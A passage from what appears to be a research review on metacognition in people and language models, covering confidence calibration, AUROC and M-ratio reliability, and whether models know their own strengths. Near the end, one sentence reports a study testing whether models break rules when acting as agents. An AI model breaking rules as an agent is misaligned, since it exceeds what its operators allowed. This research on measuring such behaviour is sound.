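- **Knowledge.** They answered general questions, such as which painter is the main representative of Cubism.
- **Dots.** They chose which of two circles contained more dots.
- **Letters and numbers.** They saw a sequence such as 7A5N2 for one second, then picked the option with the sum of the numbers and the right letters (14AN).

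The researchers correlated people's M-ratios in two ways. The usual way is to calculate an M-ratio for each person on each task and correlate these scores as if they were exact. With only 40 answers per task, though, the scores are very noisy. The alternative is a hierarchical model, which analyses everyone's ratings together. It assumes that the logarithms of people's true M-ratios follow bell curves and that the true values on different tasks are correlated to some unknown degree. It then estimates which correlations best explain all the ratings, allowing for the chance variation in 40 answers. The results were very different:

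| Pair of tasks | Skill (d') | M-ratio, separate scores | M-ratio, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and letters | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge and dots | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Knowledge and letters | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Dots and letters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

In the hierarchical model, every correlation was clearly above zero except the one between word pairs and dots. Skill doesn't seem to cause these correlations, because the highest was between knowledge and dots, where skill on one task was unrelated to skill on the other.

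The estimates are imprecise, however, and the correlation between knowledge and dots could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94. Mazancieux and colleagues had planned to use the AUROC and adopted the hierarchical model only after collecting the data. In their simulations with 40 trials, the model recovered the true correlations better than separate scores did, but with 400 trials it did not. They simulated the data with values estimated by the same model, so the simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real people meet those assumptions.

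Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the ability shared across tasks could be the ability to judge how hard a question is. Anyone can see that comparing 50 dots with 75 is easier than comparing 50 with 49, and people largely agree on which general knowledge questions are obscure. This could explain why the knowledge and dots tasks had the highest correlation. Recognising difficulty can raise an M-ratio by itself, so if this explanation is right, the ability to detect errors among equally hard questions may be less shared across tasks.

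Benwell and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which correlated much less across their tasks than the level of confidence did, at 0.16 for meta-d' and 0.09 for the M-ratio. Meta-d' rises with skill, which correlated at 0.26 across the tasks, so skill alone might explain the 0.16.

### Why the results differ

Most of the gap between the correlations of 0.69 and 0.09 comes from the statistical method, not from the people or the tasks. Both compare a dots task with a knowledge task, but Mazancieux and colleagues got 0.69 from the hierarchical model, while Benwell and colleagues got 0.09 from separate scores. With separate scores, Mazancieux and colleagues found only 0.21 for the same pair of tasks. The 95% interval for that result, 0.06 to 0.35, overlaps with the interval for Benwell and colleagues' result, about 0.00 to 0.18.

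Song and colleagues used separate scores too, but they had far more trials per task and more similar tasks. They also used the AUROC, which is more repeatable than the M-ratio.

The answer format may also matter. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) discusses two earlier studies that compared vision with memory. One used two-choice questions for both tasks and found a correlation in metacognitive efficiency between them. The other mixed two formats and found no correlation. If people use confidence differently in different formats, mixing formats can hide an ability that the two tasks share.

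### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose each person's score is their true ability plus random error. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people. If the errors on two tasks are unrelated, only the true parts make the scores rise and fall together, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

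If the true correlation is 0.6 and each score has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. A study needs about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size. Mazancieux and colleagues note that earlier studies had only 23 to 52 participants, so those studies' failure to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists.

The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but the result depends heavily on the reliability used. Benwell and colleagues used about 140 trials per task. Rahnev found that the M-ratio's reliability across days was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.29 with 200. If both tasks have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation of 0.09 implies a true correlation of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, with an interval from about 0 to 0.7.

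This correction may be too large, because Benwell and colleagues' participants did both tasks in one session. A person who is tired that day may monitor both tasks badly, which raises the correlation between the tasks instead of lowering it. The agreement between two halves of a session may therefore be the better figure to use in the correction. Guggenmos found that this agreement was at most 0.6 for studies of this length, which implies a true correlation of at least 0.15. Rahnev's higher figure of about 0.84 implies only 0.11.

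The correction also assumes that the errors on the two tasks are unrelated, which may not be quite true. The M-ratio rises slightly with a person's overall confidence, and overall confidence carries over from task to task. Some of the correlation between M-ratios could therefore come from overall confidence.

Noise has much less effect on the level of confidence. Correcting for its reliability of 0.86 raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.60. If the M-ratio also had a true correlation of 0.60 but a reliability of 0.25, its observed correlation would be 0.15, which is within the interval around 0.09. The contrast between 0.52 and 0.09 therefore doesn't prove that the level of confidence is more general than efficiency. Benwell and colleagues likewise warn that noisier estimates may explain part of the contrast.

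### A weak ability or a poorly measured one?

The low correlations may mean that people have only a weak general ability to monitor themselves, and that most of their sensitivity depends on the task. Alternatively, people may have a strong general ability that the usual scores measure badly.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* supports the idea of a weak general ability, together with separate components for perceptual and cognitive tasks. It combined ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with 253 to 547 adults. Hierarchical estimates again gave higher correlations than separate scores, so the measurement problem affects these data too.

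*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate correlation in people's metacognition across tasks. The preregistered study tested visual perception, memory for recent events, and knowledge of nutrition and the world economy, and controlled for cognitive ability. Up to 15–20% of the variation in people's metacognition was shared between tasks, equivalent to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45.

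Lund and colleagues found the lowest correlation between nutrition and economics, even though the two tasks looked alike and people did equally well on them. Separate components for different kinds of task can't easily explain this, because they would make two knowledge tasks correlate especially strongly. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may bring different expectations about themselves to different topics. Someone might judge their knowledge of food realistically but misjudge their knowledge of economics.

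The general component, whatever its size, seems to be present throughout adulthood. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* found that people's metacognitive efficiency in memory tended to correlate with their efficiency in perception, as did their level of confidence, in age groups from 18–27 to older adults. Because it compared age groups, it doesn't show that a person who monitors well at 20 still does so at 60.

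People's efficiency may also change from day to day. If the limited number of trials were the only source of noise, a reliability of 0.16 with 50 trials should rise to about 0.60 with 400, according to the standard formula for longer tests. In Rahnev's data it rose only to 0.42. If this gap reflects real changes in how well people monitor themselves, measuring efficiency more precisely within one session would not make it a stable trait.

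Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same people several tasks on several days, with hundreds of equally hard trials each time. If people's M-ratios on a dots task correlated at 0.8 with their M-ratios on the same task a month later, but at 0.1 with their M-ratios on a geography task, the ability would be stable but specific to the task. If both correlations were about 0.3, the task would make little difference, and either noise or real change over time would be keeping the correlations low. Close agreement between M-ratios from the two halves of each session would then point to real change.

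## Whether models have stable traits of confidence

Psychologists test for a trait by checking whether people keep their rank across tasks and occasions. Researchers can test language models the same way, but they must first decide what counts as one individual.

### What counts as an individual

A single run of a model has no lasting tendency of its own towards higher or lower confidence, because runs of the same model differ mainly through random sampling. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for applying psychological methods to language models, warns against analysing 1,000 outputs from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, because this makes the results look more precise than they are. Yoshizawa and colleagues did something similar with their 87 runs of GPT-4.

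A model version is a better candidate for having stable traits of confidence, because all its runs use the same trained network. But a developer can update a model without changing its name, so a later test under that name may measure a different system. Scores can also change for other reasons. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months, its AUROC on the same 598 questions rose from 0.70 to 0.76, although its number of errors barely changed (from 35 to 38). That increase would have moved it from 20th to 13th place among the 33 models in the study.

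Models in the same family, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemma, vary too much to count as one individual. The five Gemma models had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.77, and the five OpenAI models from 0.58 to 0.80. But models in a family often share data and training methods, so they aren't independent either. Eight of Cacioli's 33 models come from Anthropic, so the study contains fewer than 33 independent cases.

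When treating each model version as an individual, it helps to separate the traits it shares with other versions from its own. *Machine individuality* (2026) did this with 74.9 million ratings that 10 open models gave to over 100,000 words on 14 properties psychologists use to describe words. It divided the variation in ratings into four parts: the models' consensus about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's remaining differences on specific words, and random variation. These word-specific differences accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance.

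That percentage applies only to ratings of words, but a confidence rating has the same four parts. Suppose that models average 80% confidence on a question, and that one model is usually 5 points more confident than the rest. We would expect that model to give 85%. If it gives 70%, the 15-point difference is either noise or something specific to this model and this question, such as the model giving lower confidence on a kind of question it often gets wrong.

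### The level of confidence

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have since surpassed all of them. The questions came from six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. The models answered only yes or no, so a model's level of confidence is its share of yes answers.

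Models that answered yes more often in one condition tended to do so in others. The median correlation between conditions was about 0.5, similar to the 0.52 that Benwell and colleagues found between people's confidence on a dots task and on a geography task. Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

The evidence for a general level of confidence is weaker than the figure suggests. It comes from five conditions on only two of the benchmarks, three using mathematics problems and two using general-knowledge questions. Four of the ten pairs of conditions therefore compare answers on the same benchmark, where a high correlation is less surprising. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related.

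Skill could produce some of the correlation, since a model that can answer more questions should answer yes more often. It probably isn't the main cause, because Moran and Whiting found only a weak link between models' share of yes answers and their accuracy. Noise is also a smaller problem than in studies of people, because each share is based on hundreds of questions, so sampling error can't have hidden a correlation close to 1. Models seem to have a general level of confidence, but their ranking depends considerably on the condition.

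Newer models also differ in how confident they are. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify the answer a seventeen-year-old had written. Their mean confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, but each model's ratings varied little. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 7 points.

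A rating of 88 is therefore good evidence that the answer came from DeepSeek V4 and not from Claude Fable 5, but poor evidence of whether the answer is right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Since the models did only one narrow task, the study can't show whether they would keep the same order of confidence on another.

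Moran and Whiting suggest that training sets a model's level of confidence and could change it. Many models learn from a reward that is given only for right answers, so a guess has a better chance of earning it than an admission of uncertainty, which earns nothing, just as a wrong answer does. If this explanation is right, a model's level of confidence may persist across tasks but change in the next version.

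### Sensitivity on one benchmark

Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which covers 33 models, provides the best evidence on whether models' sensitivity is stable. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Cacioli found a correlation of 0.868 between random halves of the questions. Part of this probably comes from four Gemma 3 models with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57, which would rank near the bottom on almost any half. The correlation might be lower among models of more similar quality.

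The ranking reflects more than accuracy. GPT-5.4 and GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, were about 90% and 88% accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.79, so GPT-oss-20B's confidence was much more informative.

This is good evidence that models keep their rank on one kind of question with one way of asking for confidence. A trait would have to persist across other kinds of questions and ways of asking, but the ranking did not correlate with the one from Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test. Servajean and Servajean also found that Mistral's M-ratio differed between three language tasks, even with the same rating scale.

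Researchers have barely tested whether a model's metacognition is general, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*. Its evidence that metacognitive efficiency depends on subject matter comes from the open-question M-ratios that Cacioli later withdrew.

### Sensitivity in different subjects

The *Atlas* grouped its questions into six subject areas, with 250 questions in each. Averaged over the 33 models, the results were:

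| Subject area | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times to test how much this order depended on which questions were chosen. Applied subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting, came first in every sample. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two in 93% of the samples and natural science in 92%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, applied subjects were significantly above every area except factual recall, and no other difference was statistically significant.

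The models were least accurate on applied subjects, answering 83% of questions correctly compared with 92% in the humanities, so easy questions can't explain the high AUROC there. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge, so a model may have a clear internal signal of whether it knows the answer. On a formal problem, by contrast, a model can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. The study didn't examine the models' internal activity, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

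The six areas are also rather arbitrary groups. Across models, AUROCs on two subjects correlated at 0.17 on average, whether or not the subjects were in the same area. The order in the table therefore holds for these questions but may not apply to a new test of law or physics.

#### Profiles of single models

A model's profile is the pattern of its AUROCs across the six areas. Cacioli calculated each model's profile separately on two halves of the questions, and the median correlation between the halves was only about 0.16. The standard adjustment for halving the number of questions raises this to 0.27. Profiles this unstable give a user little basis for choosing one model for law and another for physics.

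The low correlation may mean that models have no stable profiles or that the test measured them badly. A model typically made 20 errors in an area, which leaves about ten in each half. With so few, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two areas by about 0.10, as much as the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The overall AUROC is much more repeatable, partly because it uses about six times as many errors.

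Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most uneven profile, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli concludes that the difference isn't sampling noise, because the 95% intervals (0.79–0.96 and 0.47–0.50) are far apart. But the science result is based on only seven wrong answers, in a run that stopped after 981 of the 1,500 questions.

The narrow interval for science is probably misleading. If all seven wrong answers had the top rating and only five of the 164 right ones had a lower rating, the AUROC would be 0.485. Resampling seven identical ratings always gives seven identical ratings, so the AUROC would hardly vary between resamples and the interval would be narrow. One more error with a rating below every right answer would raise the AUROC to about 0.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the widest gap among 33 models, and the most extreme result in a large group is usually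 partly due to chance.

Profiles were more similar within model families than between them, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.09, though only the Anthropic family was clearly distinct after correction. Oddly, a model's profile was more similar to those of other models in its family than to its own profile on other questions. This is probably because all the models answered the same questions and models in the same family often make the same errors, so the particular questions chosen affected their profiles in partly the same way.

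### How a newer version can score higher

A model's AUROC can rise because the model becomes less confident in its errors, or because it stops making the errors it was most confident about. Suppose a model makes ten errors. Five of them each have lower confidence than 90% of the right answers, and the other five each have lower confidence than only 40%. The AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.65. If a new version corrects four of the five more confident errors and changes nothing else, the AUROC rises to about (5 × 0.9 + 0.4)/6 = 0.82, even though the model is no less confident in the errors it still makes.

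To separate these effects, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and looked at the newer model's answers to them:

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Questions | Now right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 |
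| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, R1 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 |

Gemma 4 improved on its predecessor mainly by correcting errors. It was still very confident when wrong, averaging 91% confidence on the 32 questions that it got wrong and its predecessor had got right. Opus 4.5 corrected a smaller share of its predecessor's errors but became less confident in those that remained, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring.

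Another possible explanation for the Opus result is that Opus 4.5 became more cautious about hard questions without becoming better at telling which of its answers to them were wrong. Its confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the old errors that it now answered correctly, almost exactly as much as on those it still got wrong. Some fall was also likely because Cacioli selected questions with high confidence ratings, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when measured again.

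Sensitivity can change greatly from one model version to the next. Psychologists expect a person's traits to persist through some learning, but a new model version may come from entirely new training, so the previous version's rank is weak evidence of where the new one will rank.

### Whether models know their own strengths

A model can have a high AUROC without using any information specific to itself. For example, it could lower its confidence on obscure questions, as any other model would. Moran and Whiting tested for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on a particular question, without trying to answer it, better than models in general could.

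#### A shared sense of difficulty

They began by measuring how much models agreed on which questions they could answer. An ordinary correlation between yes-or-no answers is misleading when one model answers yes much more often than another. Suppose model A answers yes to 90 of 100 questions and model B to 30, all of which are among A's 90. The models could rank the questions identically, with B requiring more certainty to answer yes, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.22.

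Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence in every question, that these levels follow a normal curve, and that the model answers yes when its confidence is above its own cut-off. It estimates the correlation between the hidden levels, which is 1 in this example.

Factor analysis of these correlations shows how many underlying scales are needed to explain the models' answers. On the general-knowledge questions, one scale explained about 55% of the variation. Academic and legal questions also had a leading scale, but it explained less of the variation. Models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

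The mathematics and programming questions had no such dominant scale. The assumption of normal curves also failed there, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

The shared sense of difficulty was only partly accurate. On the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for the models' actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed, meaning those where between 10% and 90% of them answered yes and between 10% and 90% were right. That is a weak correlation, though removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation because it leaves less variation.

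#### Comparing models in pairs

Models that tend to be confident on the same questions may still know something about their own individual strengths, so Moran and Whiting compared the models two at a time. Suppose A and B are equally accurate, and on 40 questions A says it is confident and B says it isn't. On 20 of these, only one of them is right. A should be right on most of those 20 if the models' confidence reflects their own strengths, and on about 10 if it doesn't.

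For each question, they subtracted B's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from A's, and B's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from A's. They then correlated the two differences across questions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.04 on general knowledge, 0.03 on olympiad mathematics and 0.07 on a broader set of mathematics problems.

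Models could produce even these small values without self-knowledge. If model A is much better than model B and answers yes more often, A will often be both more confident and right, regardless of the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except the broader mathematics set.

On that set, it came from pairs that matched a reasoning model with a model without reasoning training. These pairs had a median tau of 0.13. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. This made their answers more informative, but Moran and Whiting don't count it as self-knowledge because the models used the ability they were supposed to assess.

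#### One model against the group

They also compared a model's own confidence with the average confidence of all the models. For each benchmark they chose a model with typical results, asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times with some randomness, and used its share of yes answers as its confidence. For the group, they used one answer from each model. The AUROCs for predicting the chosen model's correctness were:

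| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | The group's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

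The group did better in six of the seven cases and equally well in the other. But averaging over different models cancels some of their individual mistakes, as it does with people, so the group could do better even if the model had some knowledge of its own. A stricter test would check whether adding the model's own confidence improves a prediction that already uses the group's confidence.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little sign that a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. The study trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen could have used its greater knowledge to check Llama's answers, so the study repeated the test without showing the answers and again found little sign of such information.

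Moran and Whiting cite a positive result from a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers could. Such training may give a model self-knowledge it would otherwise lack, or teach it to use self-knowledge it already has.

### What the yes-or-no tests leave out

Moran and Whiting usually asked for confidence before the model answered, and they asked follow-up questions only after correct answers. Most studies in earlier sections asked for confidence in an answer the model had already given. Answering gives the model extra evidence, such as an inconsistency it can notice only by trying the problem. A model may therefore have weak self-knowledge before answering and still detect its errors well afterwards.

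A yes-or-no answer also omits the degree of confidence. If one model is 55% sure and another is 99% sure, both can answer yes, and the pairwise test treats them as equally confident. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models use numerical scales differently, but it could hide small differences between models.

The paper's own data suggest that some information about correctness gets lost in the model's yes-or-no answers. A simple program was trained to predict correctness from features of the question and of the text the model wrote while assessing itself, such as its length and the number of hedging words. On legal questions, this program had an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own yes-or-no answers had 0.47. The program learned from examples of the model's right and wrong answers, which the model didn't have, so the gap doesn't measure self-knowledge alone.

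There may also be little individual knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested six small models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the larger ones both with and without reasoning. They estimated how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it as

specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation possible given the noise. For accuracy in different academic subjects, the specific share was about 0.04, so a model that assumed it had the same strengths and weaknesses as other models would be almost entirely right.

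The models didn't fully use even this shared knowledge. After seeing the exact questions, a model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.43 with its true results. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with those same results at 0.62, and other models' actual results did so at 0.83.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested behaviour that differs much more between models, such as whether they break rules when acting as agents. Across all nine tests, models' predictions of their own behaviour, made after seeing the questions, correlated at 0.24 with what they did. When asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, a model's answers predicted its own behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. This is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because on some of these tests the models differed substantially from one another. However, some of the weak results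 may be due to the difficulty of forecasting how a long task will unfold.

A shared sense of difficulty can still help a user choose which answers to check. The group's AUROC of 0.75 on general knowledge would make this easier, even if every model doubted the same answers. But if two equally accurate models share the same sense of difficulty, the one with higher confidence on a question is no more likely to be right, so their confidence doesn't help a user choose between them.

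### Whether trained self-assessment carries over

If training gave a model a general ability to assess itself, the model should also assess itself better on subjects and tasks outside the training. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

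They created the training examples in these steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, with some randomness.
2. The researchers find its most common answer and the share of attempts that gave it.
3. They look up how often answers with that degree of agreement are right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 60% of the time, the target confidence is about 60%.
4. They train the model to give the common answer together with the target confidence.

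The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC rose by 0.17 and its calibration error fell by 0.57. On the mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so greater skill can't explain the improvement.

Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. On legal questions, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, a much smaller gain than on the mathematics problems, and its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20.

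#### From ratings to comparisons

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the model pairs of questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. A model that can rate its confidence in single answers should be able to do this by comparing two ratings. For pairs where GPT-4.1-mini got one question right and the other wrong, the table shows how often it chose the one it got right. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

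| New subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Training on confidence ratings significantly improved the model's comparisons between questions only in medicine. It brought no significant improvement on a second measure, whether the model chose the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. Training on comparisons didn't improve the ratings. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate skills rather than one general sense of confidence.

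Training on both ratings and comparisons gave broader gains. In the three new subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC for ratings was 0.76 after training on both tasks, compared with 0.73 after training on ratings alone. Llama's rose from 0.70 to 0.74, but its comparisons didn't benefit. The combined training may have produced an ability partly shared between the tasks, or just given the models practice in both formats.

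#### What a trained model learns

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, to predict the probability they would give to the right option on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They examined which signal the models learned to use for this prediction. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

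Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read those predictions from the models' internal activity, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

They compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, here the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

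consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

Consistency is 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A self-assessment based on consistency will therefore miss the model's most confident errors.

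On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and it gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on other arithmetic problems, but tracked consistency more closely on science and medicine questions. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency more closely on every test set. This difference seems to depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, while a medical test could cover ophthalmology when the training had not.

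Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to gauge how strongly they favour an answer, and separately learned how well they perform on familiar kinds of question. Only the first ability, which applies to any subject, carried over widely. The study tested small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models or models that reason might learn something more general.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour can also make those records out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar did this, the models predicted the trained behaviour better, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.
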